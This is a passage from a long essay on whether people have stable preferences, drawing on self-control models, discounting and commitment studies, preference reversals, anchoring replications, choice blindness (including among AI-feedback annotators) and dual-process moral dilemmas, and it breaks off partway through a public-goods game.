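In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin published a model of the individual as an organization, with a farsighted planner and a doer who cares only about the present. They considered the conflict between the two fundamentally similar to the conflict between a firm's owners and its managers, and thought that people and firms reduce it by the same techniques. A pension scheme that takes money out of a salary before the doer can spend it resembles a rule that limits what managers may do with the company's cash. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, presents the model as an account of why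 people fail to carry out plans they are able to make. In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses it to explain why dinner guests were happy when their host took away a bowl of cashews that they could have left alone. The planner and the doer are a device for explaining such behavior, and the analogy with a firm works whether or not each corresponds to a part of the brain.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie makes the strongest claim about what is inside a person, and his model has no planner. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) describes successive motivational states in limited warfare, each of which has to forestall the ones likely to replace it. The states never exist at the same time, but they can bargain, because a person who gives in today has reason to expect to give in next time.

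Suppose the choice between 100 at once and 130 a day later will come up again next week, and the person takes today's choice as a sign of what they will do then. Taking the early reward both times is now worth 100 + 70 = 170. Waiting both times is worth 91 + 91 = 182. Tying just two choices together is enough to make waiting the better policy, although the early reward would still win if today's choice stood alone. (Ainslie uses a smoother discount curve, but the reasoning is the same.)

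Such bargains have what Ainslie calls compulsive side effects. Daniel might refuse a harmless cigar at his daughter's wedding for fear of the precedent. The bargains are also fragile, because if Daniel doubts that he will refuse next week, he gains nothing by refusing tonight. So two people with the same incentives can act on opposite rankings because they expect different things of themselves. Ainslie thinks the competing interests are real, but that the self that seems to preside over them is "not a faculty but an emergent property of the internal marketplace".

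### The same behavior from one self or two

Models in which each day's self disagrees with the next often allow several outcomes, depending on what the selves expect of one another. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) avoids this by modeling a person as one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and cares about nothing after it. All the selves enjoy the same things. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self chooses, but doing so reduces both selves' enjoyment.

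Suppose the effort of resisting an immediate 100 reduces the payoff from waiting by 40. Waiting for the 130 yields only 90, so the long-run self lets the person take the 100. The day before, neither reward was immediate, so the short-run self of that day didn't care which came, and locking in the 130 took almost no effort. This is the same reversal as with a beta of 0.7. If the effort reduces the payoff by only 20, the person waits, because that yields 110.

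The dual-self model's main addition is an explicit cost of self-control. This cost explains why the same person resists temptation on some days and not on others, and Fudenberg and Levine use it to account for experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist while occupied with another mental task. The game between the selves also reduces to a single maximization problem, usually with one solution. Fudenberg and Levine cite brain imaging that links impulsive and planned choices to different areas, and their two selves partly resemble the fast and slow thinking that psychologists distinguish. Yet they say the model describes a single self with two interacting subsystems equally well.

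Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, start from one person whose preferences never change. Instead of ranking only meals, this person also ranks menus. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, and she also prefers a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish to one that serves both, because at noon the hamburger will tempt her. A standard consumer would never pay to have fewer options, since anyone can ignore a bad one. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu *A* like this:

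*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

Each maximum is taken over all the options on the menu. The function *u* ranks the options as she would if she could commit herself in advance, and *v* measures how tempting each one is. She chooses the option with the highest sum of *u* and *v*, and the cost of self-control is how much more tempting the most tempting option is than the one she picks.

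The earlier numbers fit this model exactly. Let *u* be 100 for the smaller reward and 130 for the larger, and let *v* be 40 for the smaller reward, which will be immediate, and zero for the larger. When both are on the menu, she takes the smaller reward because its sum is higher, 140 against 130, and the menu is worth 140 − 40 = 100. A menu with only the larger reward is worth 130, so she would pay up to 30 to have the smaller one removed. If *v* for the smaller reward is 20 instead of 40, she waits for the larger one, and the menu is worth 130 − 20 = 110. She would still pay up to 20 to avoid having to resist the smaller reward.

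These choices and values are the same as in the dual-self example because, as Fudenberg and Levine show, the basic version of their model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. In the limiting case where temptation is impossible to resist, Gul and Pesendorfer's consistent person also behaves just like one of Strotz's inconsistent ones.

Behavior can still count against particular models. On Strotz's account, someone who is sure to resist temptation has no use for a lock, so if such people pay for locks, self-control must have a cost. Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that combining two menus is never worse than the worse of the two. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that this assumption is too restrictive for behavior caused by temptation. For example, a person who doesn't know which of two snacks will tempt them more may do worse with both in the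 house than with either alone. To explain the effects of a busy mind, Fudenberg and Levine need a self-control cost that rises ever more steeply, which violates another of Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. But these disputes are about the cost of self-control, and a theorist can settle them either way without deciding how many selves there are.

A person can behave inconsistently even when each of their motives is consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv 2012) studies groups whose members discount the future at different but constant rates, and counts a single agent with several motives as such a group. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two motives, one that doesn't discount at all and one that multiplies value by 0.4 for each day of delay. On average, the two motives multiply a reward's value by 1 today, 0.7 tomorrow and 0.58 the day after. If the choice is between 100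 tomorrow and 130 the day after, the person prefers the 130 today, when it is worth about 75 and the 100 is worth 70. Tomorrow the person prefers the 100, because it is then worth its full value and the 130 is worth only 91.

The same reversal can therefore come from a new self every day, from two selves, from one person who feels temptation, or from a fixed mixture of motives. If the person feels temptation, the latent-value view is right, because the person has one lasting ranking and acting on it takes self-control. If there is a new self every day, the person's ranking depends on the date in a regular way. A model that fits the choices well doesn't show which explanation is correct.

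### Measuring present bias and the demand for commitment

There is better evidence on how large the reversals are. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combines 86 studies that estimate beta and delta. After correcting for selective reporting, it estimates beta at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort, such as doing tedious tasks now or later, was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. In the running example, a beta of 0.938 makes the delayed 130 worth about 122, so the average person would wait. A beta of 0.750 makes it worth 97.5, so the person would take the 100.

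One likely reason for the difference is that people don't consume money when they receive it. A participant who gets £20 today may not spend it until Saturday. Small delays in payment also matter. Imai and colleagues examined 220 estimates from 28 articles in which participants divided rewards between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. They found present bias on average, modest over-reporting of it, and large differences between studies, partly depending on how long participants in money experiments waited for a payment "today". *How Soon is Now?* reports a direct test of the effect of this delay with 494 people in Kenya. Some received same-day payments right after the session and others at the close of business, and present bias appeared only with immediate payment.

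Most of these studies ask all their questions on one day, so they show that people's answers fit the formula but not that anyone changed their mind. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* reports an experiment that followed 697 Chinese students over time as they chose among amounts of money and among healthy and unhealthy foods. The students showed strong present bias for both money and food, but a student's bias for one only moderately predicted their bias for the other. This makes it hard to treat beta as a single number for each person.

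If people know that their preferences will reverse, some of them should be willing to restrict their own later choices. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). After surveying 1,777 current and former clients, they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no extra interest and blocked withdrawals until a date or a sum that the client had set. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to do so. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. It is hard to explain why clients would give up access to their own money for nothing in return unless some of them wanted protection from their later choices, or from relatives who might ask for the money.

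Later studies suggest that commitment is a less reliable sign of what people want than it had seemed. Anett John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered people in the Philippines a savings contract with regular installments and a penalty for missing them, and 55% of those who signed up defaulted. Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many accepted a contract that would cost them money if they didn't go often enough, but about half of those people also accepted one that would cost them money if they went too often. No single view of how much they should exercise explains both choices. Willingness to commit was also only weakly related to how present-biased people were, and members who learned more about their own time inconsistency wanted the contracts less.

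Carrera and colleagues conclude that part of the demand is noise, because people value unfamiliar contracts imprecisely. The Philippine accounts changed how much people saved, so that result isn't noise in the same sense, but we can't tell from the number of people who open such an account how many have a settled wish to bind themselves. In effect, the planner can make mistakes too. If Daniel pays a clinic to fine him for every cigarette, his signing is good evidence that he values quitting, but he might have signed because the leaflet was persuasive or the receptionist was kind.

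### Why the planner's ranking should count

Even a clear plan may lack authority over the later choice that overturns it. Strotz concluded that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people should judge their own good, has no meaning when a person's rankings change with the date. He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the estate for a year and then dies, leaving it to the next. The first brother's wishes would not count as the family's just because he came first.

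Schelling's example is Ahab in an old film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and as the blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound, Ahab begs the sailors holding him down to let him go. They ignore him, and he later seems to bear them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, because anyone in Ahab's place would be grateful afterwards. But the grateful Ahab is no longer in pain, and Schelling admits to favoring the burning "with a fearlessness that makes my decision suspect". People also tend to be on the planner's side when they write about self-control. As Schelling says of people who won't get out of bed, "I write only when I am awake". He comes to think that he is taking sides with the Ahab who wants to live, and has not shown that survival is worth an hour of agony.

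One reply, which Schelling credits to the philosopher Jon Elster, is that the authentic self is the one that thinks ahead and sets traps for the other, while the other attends only to the present. This fits Daniel throwing away his cigarettes, but not a drinker who hides bottles around the house in case he resolves to stop. Being good at strategy also doesn't obviously give a self more right to decide.

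Fudenberg and Levine have a better argument. Their long-run self enjoys everything the short-run selves enjoy and also cares about the future, so following its ranking doesn't leave out any self's pleasure. This works if the selves disagree only about how much the future matters. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the right standard is less obvious when the two selves want different things in the present, which may be true of Daniel when he misses his friends outside the pub.

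Gul and Pesendorfer answer that there are no rival selves to choose between. In their model, removing a temptation makes a person unambiguously better off, because she has a single ranking of menus and it puts the shorter menu first. In Strotz's model, removing the temptation can only help one self at the expense of another. When the two models predict identical behavior, nothing she does could show which verdict is right, so an economist's conclusion that the lock was good for her depends partly on the choice of model. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to avoid this by calling one option better only if the person never chooses the other when both are available, which leaves the options unranked in reversals like Daniel's.

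Strotz would let people bind themselves as long as the binding starts a couple of years from now. He thought Mr. Smith was as good a judge as anyone of how to divide money between the Mr. Smith of 1960 and the Mr. Smith of 1970. This seems right for savings, where the selves disagree almost entirely because of the pull of the present, and delay removes that pull. It is less convincing when delay also hides something that matters, such as how much a treatment hurts. Schelling imagines surviving treatment of an infected leg with a hot iron, thanking the people who held him down, and then hearing that the other leg is infected too. He wonders whether he would take back his thanks, for fear they would think he wanted it done again.

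## Choice experiments on whether preferences are made by the asking

Daniel changes his ranking when a cigarette comes within reach, but Maya changed hers on Monday when only the question was different. She put a higher price on her life in Leeds than on the job in Vancouver, and a minute later, when asked to choose, said she would take the job. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and have known since 1971 how to produce it with options much simpler than a career.

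### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with almost the same expected value (the average payoff over many plays). Each pair had a safe bet that offered a high chance of a modest win and a long shot that offered a lower chance of a large one. They suspected that people look mainly at the chances when choosing between bets, but mainly at the prize when naming a price, because a price and a prize are both sums of money.

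One student in their study faced this pair, with a roulette wheel to decide the outcome:

- **Safe bet:** 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and 1 in 36 of losing 100. The expected value is 386 points.
- **Long shot:** 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 of losing 150. The expected value is 385 points.

According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript, the interviewee chose the safe bet all three times he saw the pair. He also priced each bet three times, always giving 400 for the safe bet, but 500, then 650, then 550 for the long shot.

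These answers expose him to what economists call a money pump. Suppose the experimenter owns both bets. The student should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, since he says it is worth that to him. He should then be willing to swap it for the safe bet, which he would rather play, and to sell the safe bet back for 400. He ends up 150 points poorer with neither bet, and the experimenter can start again.

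He was not unusual. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of bets and priced each bet separately about an hour later. Of these, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Across all the pairs, students made this reversal 43% of the time and the opposite one 3% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that a single ranking with random slips could not produce these figures, whatever the rate of slips. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since those who picked the safe bet rated their preference just as strong when they later reversed it as when they didn't.

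A further experiment with 49 pairs supports the explanation about chances and prizes. When the long shot carried the larger possible loss, more students chose the safe bet, but the prices didn't change. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet, but their choices didn't change. Reversals were less common in this experiment, which asked for buying prices instead of selling prices.

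Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the reversals, because Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students individually, with real payoffs. These students saw each pair three times and heard their earlier answers before they gave a final one. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five sometimes did. The experimenters then explained the inconsistency to eleven students. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change. One student said that the long shot's worth had shifted when he priced it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something."

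Economists doubted that the effect would survive an experiment run to their standards. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran a series "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics," but the reversals persisted. Collins and James (2015) describe them as robust to the changes of method that Grether and Plott tried, and add that Cox and Grether reduced their frequency in 1996. The effect is not confined to students. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) found in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino patrons in Las Vegas also used one strategy to choose and another to price.

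### What Slovic's thesis claims

In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded from two decades of such results that eliciting people's preferences often constructs them and does not merely reveal them. He challenged procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of options. If they don't, he asked, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?"

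The thesis is only that preferences are often constructed, so a few that hold under every method would not refute it. The meaning of "constructed" is less clear. *Values and preferences*, a review of this literature, points out that if the word only means that context influences a preference, then all preferences are constructed, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. That claim is true but too weak to settle anything about Maya. It would matter if, before her friend asked for a price, she had no ranking for the question to reveal or distort.

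Preference reversals alone don't establish that preferences are made by the asking. They rule out one ranking plus random error, but a person could have one ranking and a systematic error in one of the methods used to elicit it. *The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) traces most reversals to people overpricing long shots. If so, a defender of the latent-value view can say that the choices are right and the prices are wrong. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) offer another way for something stable to underlie the reversals. They found that, under certain conditions, the same personal scales of probability and value could account for both people's ratings of bets and their prices, if people added the two when rating and multiplied them when pricing.

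That result suggests that the student cares about winning, and about how likely he is to win, to much the same degree whatever he is asked. But to rank two bets, he needs a rule for combining those concerns, and his rule seems to depend on the task. Unless one of the rules is more truly his, he has stable concerns but no single ranking of these bets. The same could be true of Maya, who might care steadily about her father and her work while weighing them differently depending on how the question is put.

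### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published experiments that seemed to show that people form preferences with almost no prior basis. The experiments relied on anchoring, in which people's numerical answers shift towards a number they have just considered. In one experiment, summarized in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014), 55 people turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. They said whether they would pay that price for goods such as a cordless keyboard, a bottle of wine and a box of Belgian chocolates, and then named the most they would pay. People whose digits were 50 or higher offered 76% more on average than the others.

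Other experiments used something with no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched noise. People heard a sample, said whether they would listen again for a certain sum (the anchor), and then named the lowest payment they would accept for hearing it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. In one experiment with 53 people, they asked for an average of 43 cents when the anchor was 10 cents and $1.30 when it was a dollar.

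Ariely and his colleagues called the pattern coherent arbitrariness. The starting level is arbitrary, but later answers are consistent with it, so a person who first asks for a high payment keeps asking for high payments, and asks for more when the noise is longer. An observer who saw only the later answers would conclude that this person knew exactly how much they disliked the noise. Coherent answers are therefore weak evidence that a definite preference existed before the questions began.

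The effect has proved less dependable than these figures suggest. Maniadis and colleagues repeated one of the noise experiments with 116 students in Bologna. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, ran a larger test in Amsterdam with bottles of wine. Participants made their own anchors by rolling a ten-sided die twice, so they knew the number was random.

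| Experiment | People | Anchor | Average value, low anchor | Average value, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, six goods | 55 | Social security digits | $14.24 | $25.02 |
| Ariely and colleagues, noise | 132 | 10 or 50 cents | 39.8 cents | 59.6 cents |
| Maniadis and colleagues, noise | 116 | 10 or 50 cents | 19.6 cents | 25.2 cents |
| Ioannidis and colleagues, wine | 316 | Rolls of a die | €5.79 | €6.07 |

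Neither of the later differences is statistically significant. Ioannidis and colleagues also tabulate 2012 results from Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis, in which valuations after a high anchor were 96% to 100% of those after a low one.

The Bologna result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it looks. *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post by Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) on the blog Data Colada, argues that it was too noisy to count as a failure to replicate. Nearly half of the students' prices were 10 cents or less, where there is little room to go lower and people round to the nearest five. The data could rule out neither a zero effect nor a percentage effect larger than the original one. Maniadis and colleagues themselves warned against drawing a firm conclusion from one small experiment. The Amsterdam study, by contrast, had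 a very good chance of detecting an effect of ordinary size, and it found that an extra euro on the anchor raised the price by about two cents.

The studies' results probably differ because only some gave people a reason to take the number seriously. In a small meta-analysis of experiments with real stakes, Ioannidis and colleagues found a sizable effect where the anchor was informative or could have seemed so, and close to none where people could see that it was random. They classed social security digits as anchors that could have seemed informative, because about a third of the participants in one earlier study thought they were. Among anchors of this kind, the effect was stronger for unfamiliar goods than for familiar goods.

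Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021), in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price. The anchor therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in the prices people state. The correlation was 0.42 for anchors related to the item and 0.21 for random ones. The Amsterdam analysis found zero for random anchors, but Li and colleagues count social security digits as random, which may explain much of the difference.

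The largest review is more favorable to anchoring. Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effects and found that high and low anchors moved answers about 0.8 standard deviations apart, a large effect that held up after they corrected for publication bias. They too report smaller or no effects with random numbers. But their review covers numerical judgments of every kind, including what percentage of African countries belong to the United Nations. That question has a correct answer, so anchoring on it shows that people are unsure of the answer, not that it has no answer. Anchored prices could work in the same way if people have a definite taste for wine but don't know what a bottle usually costs.

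These averages also don't directly answer the question about one person. Most anchoring experiments compare people who saw a high number with different people who saw a low one, so nobody in them gives two prices for the same thing. Knowing which individuals are easily swayed would help, but Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found from more than 50,000 estimates that existing measures can't reliably identify them. Preference reversals are better evidence here because the same student gives both answers.

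### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people notice when someone changes their answer. They showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. In the other cases they explained, often in detail, why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

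Preferences for faces are passing tastes, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions instead. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and had them rate 12 statements from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements on current issues, such as whether governments ought to be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A slip with the original wording then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a reversed version underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that such surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

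Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one of the two they faced. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier. The researchers counted a reversal as detected even when the participant said only afterwards that something had felt wrong, and they left out neutral answers, which a reversal wouldn't change. The missed reversals were large, moving an answer by 4.4 points on average.

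People were more likely to catch a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed more strongly, and political activists were better at catching reversals of their answers on current issues than on general principles. But participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than the rest, and participants missed nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme answers. A strong answer on a questionnaire is some evidence of a settled opinion, but much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

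Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the people whose judgments train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of AI answers, and a model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wu had 50 online annotators choose between answers and explain their choices. On four trials each, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, labeled as their selection. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. Shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

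Wu concludes that the signal used in training is partly a product of how companies collect it. The experiment supports this only modestly. The sample was small, the texts were unfamiliar, and the annotators couldn't see the two answers side by side when they explained their choice, so some may have forgotten which was which. Some explanations even fitted the answer the annotator had originally chosen, which suggests that a trace of the first judgment survived. The comparisons also seem to have been close, since the annotators agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The missed swaps show that many annotators held their choice so weakly that they would defend the opposite one, but nobody swaps the answers in ordinary annotation, so they don't show that the original choice was wrong.

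### Discovered, inherent or changed

Charles Plott, who had set out to discredit the psychologists' results, proposed in 1996 that people do have consistent preferences but have to discover them. In his view, people at first respond on impulse, but with practice, real stakes and feedback their choices come to fit what they want. This discovered-preference hypothesis predicts that inconsistencies shrink with experience, which fits the fall in reversals that Cox and Grether found.

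But answers can also become more consistent because experience supplies a preference. After the Amsterdam participants had priced their wine, they traded it in small groups, and their prices moved towards those of the others in their group. The average distance from the group's original mean fell from €2.06 to €1.64. If each person had been discovering a private taste, it would have had no reason to resemble the tastes of whoever happened to be in the same market. Ioannidis and colleagues note that people may instead have used the others' bids to estimate the shop price. Either way, agreement among practiced answers doesn't show that anyone found a preference they already had.

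Plott's hypothesis also helps least with the decisions where people most need it. Maya can't move to Vancouver ten times to see how she likes it, the way someone can bid on wine ten times in an afternoon.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, defended the idea of "inherent preferences" in 2008. He argued that the experiments concentrate on choices within a narrow set of options, where framing has the most influence, and that people also have dispositions to like things they have never encountered. Many people took to touchscreens quickly, for example, although no survey could have found a stated preference for them before anyone had used one. This seems right, and it limits how much the experiments can show, because someone can have a definite disposition to enjoy something and still be guessing when asked about it. But such a disposition better explains how Maya would react to Vancouver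 after arriving than how she ranks it now.

A different reply to choice blindness is that participants saw what looked like their own answer, came to hold that opinion, and then explained it honestly. Later behavior supports this. Wu cites experiments in which people later preferred the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and others in which false feedback about political attitudes shifted how people intended to vote. If participants had only been polite to the experimenter, or embarrassed to admit confusion, their later preferences and voting intentions would have had no reason to change.

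If this is what happened, choice blindness shows that some preferences are easy to change, but not that they didn't exist beforehand. A traveler who believes that a train leaves at 9:10 may change her mind when the station board shows 9:40, but she still had a belief before she saw the board. It is disturbing that the participants changed their minds without learning anything about surveillance or terrorism, only what they had supposedly said about them. On topics like these, people seem to work out what they think partly from the record of what they have said, so they can come to hold an opinion that was falsely attributed to them.

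### Where the asking makes the preference

The case that preferences are constructed by the question is strongest for numbers people have never had to produce, such as a price for enduring a noise or for a long-shot bet. Even then, part of the preference usually stays the same when the question changes. People knew without an anchor that a minute of noise is worse than ten seconds, so the construction view is right about the price but wrong about the order. Much the same was true of the people who ranked causes of death consistently while their implied dollar values differed a hundredfold.

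Close calls are the other case where the asking seems to matter most. The bets in each of Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs had nearly equal expected values, and people were less likely to notice that their opinions had been reversed when they held them weakly. When someone values two options almost equally, a small influence from the wording, or from a mistaken memory of their last answer, is enough to put one ahead. But the latent-value view also predicts that errors will change the order most often in close calls, so these cases fit both views. Only the systematic direction of the preference reversals clearly counts against simple noise.

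The experiments give little support to the idea that asking creates people's preferences for familiar goods when they can see that a number is random, and even less to the idea that it creates opinions they hold strongly and act on. They provide almost no evidence about lasting personal commitments, since an opinion about e-mail surveillance that someone gives in a park is not much like a daughter's attachment to her father. Maya very probably made up the £25,000 figure when her friend asked. She ranks Vancouver and Leeds so closely that the question itself may decide which she prefers. Whichever she chooses, the experiments give no reason to doubt that she cares about her father.

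## Intuitive and deliberate judgments compared in experiments

Maya answered her friend's questions on the spot. If she had spent a weekend comparing Vancouver and Leeds on paper, she might have answered differently. Many people would trust the weekend answers more, while others would say the quick ones were more sincere. Psychologists have compared fast and slow answers mostly in moral dilemmas, but also in games with money and in a study of posters. Some philosophers have used the results to argue about which answer a person should stand by.

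### Two kinds of thinking

According to dual-process theories, people reach judgments in two ways. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, describes Type 1 processes as quick, effortless and unconscious, and Type 2 processes as slower, effortful and conscious. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls them System 1 and System 2. People use Type 1 to recognize a friend's voice and Type 2 to fill in a tax form. The planner and the doer of the economists' models fit this picture well, which might suggest that each kind of thinking has its own values.

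Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, deny that mental processes come in two such kinds. On the usual account, one kind is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and the other has the four opposite features. Melnikoff and Bargh think nobody has shown that these features go together. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* explains that this first answer fits neither kind. It is uncontrollable, since no experiment has led people to think of a different number first, but it is also intentional, since it occurs only to people trying to solve the puzzle.

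Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, object that dual-process theorists have themselves rejected the view being criticized. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* had already proposed a narrower view, in which Type 1 processes supply a default answer and Type 2 reasoning sometimes intervenes. Type 2 reasoning differs from Type 1 in that it relies heavily on working memory and allows people to think about hypothetical cases.

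The narrower theory seems defensible, but it gives little reason to divide a person's values into two kinds. Maya's pull towards Leeds at dinner is quick, yet she is fully aware of it, and she may have caused it by choosing to think about her father. A default answer and a considered answer can also serve the same concerns.

### Trolleys and footbridges

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene developed a moral version of the theory that does assign different values to the two processes. He and his colleagues used two cases that philosophers had argued about for decades. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) reproduces their wording. In one case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and the driver can hit a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a very large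 stranger off a footbridge and into the trolley's path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

Greene proposes that the thought of pushing someone to his death sets off a strong Type 1 reaction, which reasoning rarely overrides, while the switch provokes little or no reaction. He therefore expected deontological judgments, which people naturally justify by rights and duties, to come from quick emotional processes. He expected utilitarian judgments, which people justify by adding up the consequences for everyone, to come from slow reasoning.

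Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, review the evidence from the first brain-imaging study, which Greene's team published in 2001. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas associated with working memory. People were also slow to call pushing appropriate, which the team took as a sign that they had to overcome an emotional reaction first. But the scans compared the two kinds of dilemma, so they gave no evidence that people who approved of an act used different parts of the brain from people who rejected it.

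Greene (2009) conceded that a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues had "convincingly overturned" his team's interpretation of the timing result, though he argued that newer studies still supported the theory. Kahane (2012) added dilemmas in which most people find the utilitarian answer obvious. People found counterintuitive judgments harder, whether those judgments were utilitarian or deontological. So the effort in the footbridge case may come from going against one's first reaction, whatever that reaction is.

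Greene's team ran a more direct test in 2008. They had 82 students judge dilemmas like the footbridge, some while also watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but did not affect non-utilitarian judgments, which fits the theory. However, it did not make utilitarian judgments rarer, so the result does not show that the students switched to different values when they were busy.

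Many researchers have since tried to change people's answers by hurrying them, tiring them, occupying their memory or telling them to think carefully. Rehren pooled 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant, and it was still not significant for dilemmas like the footbridge alone. In a large experiment reported in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, the 543 people who answered under time pressure gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time, and the 559 who answered after a delay did so 45.3% of the time. This difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction.

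There is better evidence that people who are good at reasoning tend to give utilitarian answers. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports this link in eight studies. But the link is a difference between people, which could arise because people who like to reason have come to care more about consequences over the years. In that case, their quick answers would be utilitarian too.

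Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested Greene's account by having each person answer the same dilemma twice. People gave their first answer under a deadline while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for reasoning. Then they saw the dilemma again and gave a final answer without either constraint. Most people whose final answer was utilitarian had also given that answer the first time, whereas Greene's account predicts that they would usually begin with a deontological answer and correct it.

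The first answers may not be purely intuitive, because some people may have reasoned despite the deadline and the memory task. Even so, this is the most useful dilemma experiment for questions about one person, because it follows the same individual from a fast answer to a slow one. It suggests that someone facing the footbridge dilemma has two quick reactions, one against killing the stranger and one for saving the five. Deliberation mostly leaves the stronger one in place. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2022) generalizes the point and criticizes models in which people can reach some answers only by deliberating.

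None of these experiments measures values directly. Quinlan and Cohen point out that researchers label an answer utilitarian or deontological without knowing how the person reached it. If half of a group would hit the switch, the group might contain equal numbers of utilitarians and deontologists, or everyone might be guessing. Berker notes that nearly all deontologists approve of hitting the switch, although Greene classifies that answer as characteristically consequentialist. Someone who refuses to push the stranger may value the stranger's rights, or may doubt that a human body would stop a trolley.

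### Is the first impulse generous?

David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak argued in 2012 that people's intuitions are often more cooperative than their considered choices. On their account, people who benefit from cooperating in daily life make it a habit, which they follow even where it doesn't benefit them, until they stop to think. If so, many people would have a generous set of values for quick decisions and a selfish one for slow decisions.

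Their evidence came from a game in which four strangers each receive $4 and decide privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with $8. If one player keeps the $4 while the others give theirs, that player leaves with $10 and the others with $6. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Among those who kept to these limits, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their $4.

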